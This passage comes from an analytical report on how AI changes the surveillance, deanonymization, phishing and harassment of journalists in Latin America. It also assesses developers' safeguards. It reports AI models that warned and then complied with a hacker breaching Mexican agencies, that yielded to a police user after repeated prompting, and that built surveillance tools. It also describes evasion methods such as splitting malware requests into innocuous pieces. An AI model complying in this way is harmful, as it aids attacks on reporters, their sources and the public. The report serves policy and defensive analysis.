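Deepfakes are still a small part of the abuse. Euronews' *Virtual rape AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026) describes a UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries. Six per cent reported being targeted with deepfakes, according to Radio Generation's *UN Women report warns of rising AI-driven online abuse targeting women journalists* (2026). Twice as many reported having had personal images shared without their consent, which requires no AI.

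*Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (Reporters Without Borders, 2026) counts at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. The most common kind uses a familiar face to scam the public. A fake investment advertisement showing a presenter's face damages the presenter's credibility, but the scammer probably doesn't care what the presenter reports.

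The sexual deepfake of Mengolini and the Chilean candidate's television spot caricaturing three reporters were both direct attacks on journalists. The spot made a false claim that viewers might believe, but the deepfake could humiliate Mengolini even if every viewer knew it was fake, so exposing it as fake would do little to repair the harm.

#### AI presenters in Venezuela

In August 2024, Venezuelan news outlets used the same kind of technology to protect journalists. They introduced two AI-generated presenters, El Pana ("the buddy") and La Chama ("the girl"), to read news that reporters still gathered and wrote.

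The presenters aren't deepfakes because they don't depict real people, and they told viewers that they were artificial. But viewers lose a familiar face they could hold responsible for a mistake, and the government could produce similar presenters of its own.

### People, bots and AI in each case

| Case | What people did | Evidence of automated accounts | AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|---|
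| Mengolini, Argentina | Officials and supporters reposted a video; some supporters made threats | None published | Two videos |
| Pro-Bukele network, 2022 | Paid workers ran anonymous accounts | Former workers described bots | None reported |
| #GloboLixo, Brazil, 2021 | Politicians and supporters attacked journalists | The study did not test for bots | None reported |
| Mexico, 2012 | A consultancy built a network | The consultant's own claim of 150,000 accounts | None reported |
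| Troll farm, Nicaragua, 2021 | State employees ran fake accounts | Meta's case rested on fake accounts run by people | None reported |
| Television spot, Chile, 2025 | A candidate broadcast it | None | Caricatures of three journalists |

Most of the abuse in these cases came from people. The bots mainly repeated messages, which needs only simple software. AI generated the images and video in two cases from 2025. Nothing published shows that it chose the targets or ran the accounts in any of these cases.

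### Do leaders' words matter more than bots?

Many people who study these campaigns think bots get too much attention. In all the reports it reviewed, lavaca found that attacks begin when a real person, generally an official or a prominent government supporter, posts or reposts a message. The abuse is heaviest that day and then continues at a lower level. *Informe sobre libertad de expresión en Argentina 2025* (Lozano, Castello and Linares, 2025) likewise says that stigmatising campaigns came from the presidency and its spokespeople before allied accounts and some media repeated them. Both reports involve journalists' organisations that are in open conflict with Milei, but his posts are public and anyone can check the order of events.

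Costa Rica may show how hostility started by officials develops over time. The state's share of attacks on journalists there fell from 75% in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025, while people outside the state made most of the stigmatising statements. The local monitor thinks citizens have taken over the hostility that officials started. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if citizens had become angry with the press for their own reasons.

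Broniatowski came closest to testing the effect of leaders' words. The study tracked weekly trust scores, in a set of about 25 million tweets, for seven Brazilian journalists whom politicians close to Bolsonaro had attacked by name. Some journalists' scores fell after an attack. One man's scores showed no consistent change after four attacks by Bolsonaro's sons, and one woman's had already dropped sharply before Eduardo Bolsonaro called her a "leftist militant". Seven people are too few for a statistical test, and the results don't show that a leader's insult consistently turns the public against a reporter.

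Leaders probably matter most in choosing the target and making abuse seem acceptable, which bots can't do because few people care what an unknown account says about a journalist. Bots and paid trolls add volume and persistence, which can make the hostility of a few hundred people look like national opinion and fill a reporter's notifications for weeks.

The comparison does not hold in El Salvador, where the former workers say that government officials supervised the trolls. Removing fake accounts there would have shut down part of a state operation. Removing them would have helped Mengolini much less, because the attackers in that case included a president and a congresswoman posting under their own names.

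## What more capable AI changes

People did most of the work in the cases described so far. A Colombian sergeant mapped a reporter's contacts, paid workers ran accounts for the Salvadoran government, and someone in Mexico tailored malicious text messages to individual targets. More capable AI can do much of this work, so fewer people can watch more journalists for less money. AI helps less when an attacker lacks something other than labour, such as access to a phone network.

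The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, mainly sees misuse of those models. It also has a commercial interest in making its models look powerful and its investigators look vigilant. The surveillance cases involve China, Iran, Mali and a company that apparently had customers in the Persian Gulf. They are evidence of what security agencies can already do with AI, but they don't show that any agency in Latin America has done it.

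### Choosing whom to watch

Monitoring offices have long been able to collect posts faster than their staff could read them. According to Anthropic, an Iranian unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that produced a list of 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At ten seconds per tweet, one person reading six hours a day would need about 72 days to read them all. Part of the analysis counted who interacted with whom, which ordinary software could already do.

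AI can greatly reduce the staff needed for surveillance. Chinese intelligence monitoring of religious groups went from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

One case has a thin connection to Latin America. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every answer. The product was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it, and Anthropic saw no sign that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. In 2023 Forbidden Stories found a brochure for a similar S2T product in leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure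 doesn't show that the military bought the product, but it suggests that this kind of product had reached the region's armed forces.

Automated profiling also makes errors harder to catch. The Colombian army compiled its files one by one, so somebody could in principle have noticed that Villamizar was a former peace negotiator. An office that labels thousands of people a month won't check most of the labels.

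### Identifying anonymous accounts

A reporter who posts under a false name, or a civil servant who criticises a ministry on a forum, has usually been safe because identifying each person took a skilled investigator hours of collecting small details, such as a former employer or a home town. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does the same job.

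The researchers first took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person 226 times (67%) and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

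At those prices, checking 1,000 accounts would cost at most $4,000. If those accounts were as easy to identify as the ones in the test, the buyer would get about 670 correct names and 74 wrong ones, and could not be certain which were which.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarised each person's posts, and a search program found the 100 most similar accounts. Stronger models then picked the likeliest match and rated their confidence in it. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

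These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is careful. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their CV are not hiding. The results were also much weaker when accounts revealed little. The researchers matched film fans across different Reddit forums using only their opinions of films, at a threshold where 90% of matches were correct. They identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A source who posts twice is still hard to identify, but a columnist who has written under a pseudonym for years may have revealed enough to be identified.

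An official looking for a leaker would usually have a much shorter list than 89,000 people. With 1,000 candidates, the system found 68.3% of its targets at the same 90% threshold, compared with 55.2% with 89,000. But in these tests the right person was always on the list. If the leaker isn't on the official's list, for example because they work in another ministry, any name the system produces will be that of an innocent person.

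The accounts came from forums where most people write in English. Current models handle Spanish and Portuguese well, so the method would probably work in Latin America too, but the experiments did not test that.

### Tracking people

Governments used to buy tracking systems from specialist companies. Anthropic says that in Mali, a single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry. It also writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component.

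The First Mile system that Brazil's intelligence agency bought did far less than Mali's system. The total cost of Mali's system is not public, but building it took far fewer programmers than it once would have. Claude wrote software for it, but the call records came from the phone networks, which a national intelligence service can tap and a small-town mayor generally cannot. Surveillance that uses advertising data or facial recognition has a similar limit, because someone still has to buy the data or control the cameras.

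### Personalised deception

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. A message about the story a reporter is working on is more tempting than a fake bank notice, but it takes research, which is the hard part for the sender. A language model can do that research from public posts in minutes.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings to AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personal detail. They chose to open the link in 36.9% of responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the most personal messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personal, which must have averaged about 56. The gain is modest given how widely individual ratings varied around the overall average of 60, and the second level of detail made no clear difference.

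In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated phishing emails that a language model had written using public social media data, and a comparison group rated conventional phishing emails. The first group found its emails somewhat more realistic than the second group found theirs. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious participants found it. Both groups judged the messages as part of a study, so the results can't predict how a wary investigative reporter would react to one at work.

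AI that writes fluent local Spanish or Portuguese helps a foreign contractor more than a Mexican police officer or a Brazilian politician, who already speaks the language. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who knew no Arabic but used Claude over several days to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. Imitating a source from Sinaloa or a court clerk in Recife is probably no harder, because there is far more Spanish and Portuguese text to train on than text in Syrian dialect.

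AI also reduces the work of gaining a target's trust before an attack. The people who targeted Carmen Aristegui and her son sent dozens of texts, some of them crude, and each had to get a click without any earlier conversation. A model could discuss a leaked contract with 40 reporters for two weeks before sending any of them a link.

An attacker who can't hack a reporter's phone can still send a message asking for a password, which may be enough to read the reporter's email.

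### Finding software flaws

Zero-days are expensive partly because few people can find them, and AI is making that skill less rare. Anthropic describes a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. The group had Claude look for flaws in security products around the clock, even while its members were away. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. In separate research, the group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

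Newer AI models are better at hacking. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The warning came after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute had planted no flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way in.

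None of these results involves a phone, and no published evidence shows that AI has produced a zero-click attack for use against a journalist. But the skills involved overlap enough with those needed for such an attack that it would be unwise to assume AI can't produce one.

### Listening to forty people

An agency that has tapped phones or turned on their microphones still has to go through the recordings. Suppose it is watching 40 people who each produce three hours of speech a day. Listening to all 120 hours would take 20 people six hours each. If software transcribes everything and flags 5%, one person can review the six flagged hours.

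How well this works depends on two kinds of error. The software may miss something the agency wanted to hear, or flag conversations of no interest. If *r* is the share of audio that is relevant, *c* the share of relevant audio that the software catches, and *f* the share of irrelevant audio that it wrongly flags, then:

*hours left to hear = 120 × [r × c + (1 − r) × f]*

The table assumes that 1% of the audio, or 72 minutes a day, is relevant.

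| Illustrative case | Relevant audio caught | Irrelevant audio flagged | Hours left to hear | Listeners needed | Relevant minutes missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80% | 4.2% | 6.0 | 1 | 14 |
| More false flags | 80% | 20% | 24.7 | 5 | 14 |
| More missed flags | 50% | 4.2% | 5.6 | 1 | 36 |
| Better software | 95% | 1% | 2.3 | 1 | 4 |

False flags add to the wage bill, but not enough to require the original 20 listeners. The starting example already counts about five irrelevant hours among the six flagged. Listeners may also need context. If they had to hear four more minutes of conversation for every flagged minute, the six hours would become 30, and the agency would again need five people.

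Missed flags are more of a problem for the agency, because it can't tell what it has missed.

#### How good the transcripts are

*Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) found that YouTube's automatic captions got 18% of words wrong for Mexican speakers and 24% for Argentines. The captions captured 91% of names and similar terms in the Mexican recordings and 81% in the Argentine ones. The Mexican recordings were public talks, while the Argentine ones were mostly volunteers reading prepared sentences, so accent may not explain the whole gap. All of these recordings were probably clearer than a phone call made from a bus.

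Other software is more accurate on some recordings. *Whisper-LM* (2025) reports that the latest large version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model anyone can download, has error rates of about 3% to 15% on three sets of Spanish recordings.

A spy looking for a source doesn't need a perfect transcript. If the software misses 19% of names and its errors are independent, the chance of missing a source's name all three times it comes up is under 1%. In practice the chance is often higher, because software that mishears an unusual surname once is likely to mishear it again.

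Errors also cluster on particular speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested software on five minutes of spontaneous speech from each of thirteen people. The software got between 3% and 32% of words wrong, depending on the speaker. An agency could follow most of its 40 targets easily but miss much of what one or two of them said.

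Less common languages give people more protection from automated transcription. In tests on the same collection of recordings, the speech recognition model Whisper had a word error rate of 4.4% in Spanish and 38.9% in Basque. Reporters who speak to sources in Quechua or a Mayan language may have similar protection for now, though the tests covered neither.

#### Where automated listening is already in use

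US prisons have used automated listening for years. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the company LeoTech began selling a tool in 2017 that transcribes prisoners' calls and flags keywords, and that many of the big prison phone companies now include AI monitoring by default. One of them, Securus, has trained a model on years of calls and messages. Scripps News reports that the company's president claims the model can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

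Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 uses language models to transcribe, translate and search Palestinians' conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Commanders who don't know Arabic can now select suspects from the material themselves. Intelligence sources told the magazine that this had greatly increased arrests, and that the number of arrests mattered more than the models' accuracy.

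The calculation above assumes that someone checks what the software flags. An agency that can detain people on a vague suspicion may not bother, so it would need even fewer listeners, and the people it wrongly arrested would suffer for its errors.

### AI-assisted break-ins in Latin America

The region already has a well-documented case of AI-assisted hacking, although journalists were not the known targets. Between December 2025 and early 2026, an unknown hacker used Claude, and at times ChatGPT, to break into Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker prompted Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses, write programs to exploit them and automate the data theft. According to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned about malicious intent but eventually complied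 and ran thousands of commands.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports that 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data were stolen. The security firm SOCRadar counts at least nine government organisations among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 and a municipal water utility. Dragos, an industrial security firm, does not attribute the attack to anyone.

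Two other security companies describe similar intrusions. Trend Micro found two campaigns in which AI agents helped attack governments and financial organisations in Latin America, from the first break-in to the theft of data. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reports AI-assisted attacks on ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador and on Brazil's financial sector. Each company names the attackers differently, and some of these reports probably describe the same campaign, so counting them as separate cases would probably overstate the total.

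According to SOCRadar, the data stolen in Mexico included civil registry, health and electoral records, and the attacker built tools to query systems live. Such records often contain home addresses, so anyone who bought a copy could look up a reporter without asking an official or hacking a phone. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so.

In a European case from spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to attack political parties, media and think-tanks. The activist planted code on one outlet's website to collect details about readers' browsers and hunt for the editorial staff's logins. The activist also built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records, so that people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name.

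On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported the same pattern more widely, with "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said they exploited no new weaknesses. Attackers who once thought a small newsroom wasn't worth their time may now try its old website or reused passwords.

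### Accounts that answer back

Simple bots repeat messages, so troll operations have needed people to argue with their targets. A language model can respond to a reporter's replies in a different voice for each account.

The best evidence that AI can imitate a real person in live conversation comes from an influence operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The same method could be used to impersonate a reporter to their sources.

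Most of the influence operations Anthropic found had little success with the public. A French advertising firm whose targets included Brazil ran about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

Public reach matters for a campaign to change opinion in Brazil, but it is a poor measure of harassment, which can work even if the targeted reporter is the only person who reads it. Three hundred accounts with no followers can still fill her notifications.

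AI-written abuse would also be harder to detect, because a model can phrase the same insult 300 ways instead of copying it. Timing, login records and shared payment details would still help with detection.

Deepfakes have also become easier to make. According to Anthropic, one Iranian operator used Claude to help automate producing propaganda in the cloned voices of three writers. The harm a deepfake does still depends largely on who spreads it, as in Mengolini's case.

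### Who gains most

AI lets states that already buy spyware use more of the recordings and call records they collect. The number of people monitored in the calculation could rise from 40 to 400, with ten listeners instead of 200.

More capable AI gives criminal groups and local politicians access to skills they didn't have. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings, AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That is probably too strong a claim for phones, where the best attacks remain expensive, but it is more convincing for email accounts, badly maintained websites and stolen databases. The NCSC is more cautious even there, and wrote in a blog post that the hacking tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

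AI may add very little to the murders of local reporters, whose killers often already know where to find them.

More capable AI probably changes the most for provincial police forces and smaller government agencies. Many already control cameras or can request registry data, and AI supplies the analysis and programming skills they lack. A mayor with no access to such data mainly gains the ability to harass journalists and steal their passwords, while a gang with a contact inside an agency could get nearly everything the agency has.

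### The case that little will change

Sceptics can point out that the worst offenders already had the tools they needed. The Salvadoran Pegasus infections and the Colombian army's files on journalists both predate today's AI models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

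This argument works well for the most prominent journalists but less well for the people around them. A government may have a few dozen reporters it would most like to silence, and if it bought spyware, it could already watch them. But each reporter may have hundreds of contacts, and no agency could listen to them all when one employee could get through only six hours of audio a day. The cost of that labor protected many sources, though it was never a legal safeguard.

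#### AI for defence

AI also helps the people who fix software. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November 2026 that AI was allowing companies to find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel, core software that Android phones also use, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC later found more AI-assisted attacks, but these used old weaknesses.

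AI could make zero-click attacks more expensive if it helps phone makers find flaws before spyware companies do. Reporters would benefit only if their phones still received updates, so those with the oldest phones would miss out.

Forensic investigators could use AI to read phone logs or compare suspicious messages from hundreds of journalists. This would be especially useful in countries with no equivalent of R3D. But no model can recover a trace that spyware has completely erased, and attackers can automate their work too. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Spyware companies that did the same could more frequently change the details that investigators rely on.

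### A judgement for each method

High confidence here means reports of real use agree with experiments or simple arithmetic. Low confidence means the evidence comes from related tasks.

| Method | Likely effect of more capable AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpatrolling and profiling | Much cheaper; a small office can profile thousands of people | High |
| Identifying anonymous accounts | A few dollars instead of hours of work for people who post a lot; a smaller effect for those who post little | High for English-language forums, moderate for the region |
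| Phone-network and advertising data | Cheaper software and analysis, but access to the data still limits who can use them | Moderate |
| Live facial recognition | Little change to the matching itself; easier to combine matches with other records | Low |
| Phishing | Much less work per target, and slightly more convincing messages | Moderate |
| Mercenary spyware | More people can find flaws, but makers can also fix them faster; the net effect on phones is unclear | Low |
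| Sorting intercepted audio | A handful of listeners can replace twenty, with more errors for some speakers and languages | High for cost, moderate for accuracy |
| Coordinated harassment | Cheap accounts that can converse and are harder to detect; leaders still matter most in choosing the target | Moderate |
| Deepfakes | Cheaper and easier to produce; the harm still depends on who spreads them | Moderate |

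## Safeguards in AI models

When a surveillance unit uses a commercial AI model, its requests usually go to computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account. These safeguards would not have stopped the region's known Pegasus infections or the phone tracking in Brazil, since there is no published evidence that AI was used in either. They matter for work that AI makes cheaper, such as profiling, phishing and sorting recordings.

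### Terms of use

Anyone who signs up for a model accepts rules on how to use it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has applied in its current form since 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older.

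| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking people | No tracking of anyone's location, online activity, communications or contacts without consent, and no building tools for it | No monitoring or profiling of people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Facial recognition | Not for tracking people without consent | No face databases without the consent of the people in them; no live identification in public | No use of biometrics without the consent the law requires |
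| Profiling journalists | No dossiers or unmasking of anonymous people in order to harass, surveil or harm them | No classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits; no harassment | No specific rule, but general bans on monitoring and harassment |
| Government customers | No use in decisions to investigate or arrest, but contracts can adapt the rules | Police, intelligence and national security use only with OpenAI's approval | No specific rule |
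| Other exceptions | Journalism, authorised security research and some other uses, if they serve no banned purpose | Case by case, for approved partners | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or where public benefits outweigh the harm |

None of the three companies has a rule specifically against spying on journalists, though Anthropic interprets its surveillance ban as covering dossiers on them.

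Small differences in wording could matter in a dispute. A police officer who compiles a reporter's public posts could argue that the posts are not "private or sensitive information", much as the Colombian army's lawyers did. Anthropic's rule leaves less room for this argument because it covers online activity in general, including data that somebody has already collected. Google's rule on biometrics depends on local law, so it adds little protection where police don't need consent.

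OpenAI previously banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out might still allow legal monitoring. OpenAI's current wording closes this gap by requiring authorisation from the people whose information is involved.

The exceptions for governments are a bigger problem in Latin America, where state actors carry out about half of recorded attacks on the press. Anthropic can agree to different terms with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining limits adequate. OpenAI reviews police and intelligence uses one by one, and rules out mass domestic surveillance and any use that evades oversight. Such exceptions exist for good reason, since a prosecutor investigating a reporter's murder may need to search thousands of messages. But the Colombian army's file on María Alejandra Villamizar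 concerned one person, so a ban on mass surveillance would not have covered it. The developer would have had to judge the army's reasons, probably from what the army told it.

Google also offers health models that developers can download and adapt. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking people without their consent and covers adapted versions of the models. Its terms on tracking are as strict as those for Google's online products, but Google can't see how the models are used on other people's computers.

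### Identity checks

A developer can check a customer's name, payment details and location before granting access. These checks don't reveal what the customer intends to do, and they are fairly easy to get around. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the company banning accounts, probably from China, that used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT and wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. Anthropic reports that criminals attacked other organisations for about three weeks using one stolen access key, whose real owner had presumably passed any checks.

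A Latin American police force would rarely need to hide its identity or location to use an AI model. An officer in a country where the service is available could sign up under their own name and pay with a normal card.

Stricter checks make more sense for narrow, dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for looser limits on hacking work, so unverified users get less help breaking into a phone or email account. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models, which could reduce the illegal resale that Britain's cyber agency found attackers using.

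Extending identity checks to everyone would also affect reporters. An exiled journalist who works under a pseudonym has good reason not to give another company a copy of their passport.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A model can identify them only from the conversation, so refusals work best at the last step of targeting, when a user explicitly asks for threats or a smear campaign.

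OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, including through negative comments from fake accounts. The refusal worked as intended but achieved little. Two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. By the user's own account, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did.

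Some users respond to a model's refusal by asking again. Anthropic says Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese police operation, but after further prompting wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The term could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements.

AI models refuse surveillance requests less reliably when the user asks for software. The Iranian units that Anthropic banned could not get Claude to carry out explicit profiling, but Claude often helped them build surveillance tools. These included a program that matched phone numbers to identities and another that filed mass complaints against Telegram accounts.

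The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, notably at the *Uyghur Post*, using bot networks and mass complaints to platforms. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create large numbers of fake personas, but it helped produce detailed plans to suppress Uyghur media. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* specifically bans bulk complaints and coordinated harassment, so the model failed to apply a rule that already covered the request.

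### Filters on requests and outputs

Filters are separate programs that check what a user sends and what the model is about to return. They can block a harmful answer even when a user has found a way to make the model write it. Anthropic uses filters in selected fields, and its two programmes for adjusted access cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. Filters are therefore most likely to interrupt the third step of targeting, getting into a journalist's phone or accounts.

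Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra protections against such use. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since some misuse may have gone unnoticed and attackers got adequate results from the company's weaker models.

Attackers can get around filters by splitting up the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the models refused a Russian-speaking group's direct requests for malicious code. The group instead asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code, which it probably assembled into malware elsewhere.

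A stricter filter would catch more of these pieces but would also block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose a service receives a million translation and summary requests a day, and 100 of them come from people spying on journalists. A filter that catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 90 abusive requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be abusive.

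A filter that blocks phishing messages could also block requests from the people it is meant to protect, such as a reporter who pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is phishing. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them.

### Monitoring across sessions

Monitoring an account over days or weeks can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who follow up leads from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Google also combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

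Monitoring accounts for misuse is the safeguard most likely to interrupt the first step of surveillance, choosing whom to watch, because automated profiling is repetitive. A reporter may ask a model to summarise the replies to an article, whereas the account that Anthropic linked to the surveillance vendor S2T repeatedly submitted batches of posts and requested the same details about every author. Anthropic banned the account while the product was still a pilot.

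Safeguards don't always work so well. In another Chinese police case, Claude complied over many sessions and nobody intervened. People who misuse AI also divide their work among several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. It helps when companies share information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics, 50 at a time.

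Monitoring can expose journalists' confidential material. If a reporter uploads leaked documents to a commercial model and something in the account looks suspicious, an employee of the developer may read them.

### Bans and public reports

A ban is most useful before the customer has finished building the tool. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's national surveillance platform, but the intelligence service already had the software and runs it on its own machines with a local model. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that other banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models.

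OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. According to its operators, the tool was meant to find calls for protests over human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The code mostly relied on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI banned the accounts, which took away the operators' programming assistant, but the tool did not need ChatGPT to run.

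Other bans involved similar projects:

- OpenAI banned a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client.
- It banned another user who asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs.
- Anthropic banned an account that it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.

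Google responds more gradually. It notifies users of violations, may restrict the accounts of those who repeat them, and allows appeals. Appeals help reporters whose research looked like stalking, but warnings also give real stalkers time to adapt.

Developers that publish the cases they find help other companies recognise the same users. The reports can also support earlier investigations, as Anthropic's findings on S2T did for Forbidden Stories' work. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes those it selected as the most notable and novel, so the number of published cases does not indicate how common such misuse is.

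Anthropic says it shares information with industry partners and, where appropriate, authorities, but in much of Latin America the authorities may be doing the spying. Anthropic's accounts of the surveillance cases don't describe any warnings to the journalists whose names appeared in the files. Apple warns people targeted by spyware without naming the attacker, and AI developers could do the same when they can identify a target safely.

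#### Bans connected to Latin America

At least three published cases have a clear connection to Latin America, but none involved surveillance of journalists. One is the theft of Mexican government data, in which the hacking lasted about a month, according to Claims Journal (2026). Schneier relays that Anthropic banned the accounts involved. OpenAI told Claims Journal that its tools had refused to help, and it also banned the hacker's accounts, but neither company's bans could recover the stolen data.

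OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write long articles in Spanish. Latin American news sites published the articles, mostly under one person's name. OpenAI also disrupted an investment scam, very likely run from Nigeria, whose operators had asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads.

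None of the bans described here involved a Latin American agency building a tool to watch or harass reporters. Agencies in the region may not have tried to build one, may have escaped detection, or may be running a model on their own computers.

### The same task for a reporter and a spy

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Much of the work of surveilling journalists falls into this zone, because reporters and spies both transcribe recordings, translate messages, summarise documents and search for people. Three requests show how far a developer can tell innocent use from abuse.

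Suppose a user asks for 300 insulting messages, each in a different voice, to send to a named reporter until she stops writing. The model can refuse based on the wording alone, and all three companies ban harassment. The user might then ask for 300 critical reactions to one of her columns, a request that a researcher testing a comment filter might also make. The model could well agree, but the messages would probably be milder than the user wanted.

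Requests to identify who runs or funds an anonymous account are harder to judge. OpenAI describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticised that government. The model gave only public information, which did not include the funding sources. Julia Mengolini's team had similar questions about the accounts that attacked her in Argentina. Anthropic's rule against unmasking people depends on whether the user intends harm, but a spy can claim to be a reporter. One compromise would be for a model to help show that several accounts act together without naming a private person. That would protect an anonymous source, but it would also hinder an honest reporter trying to expose whoever runs a troll farm.

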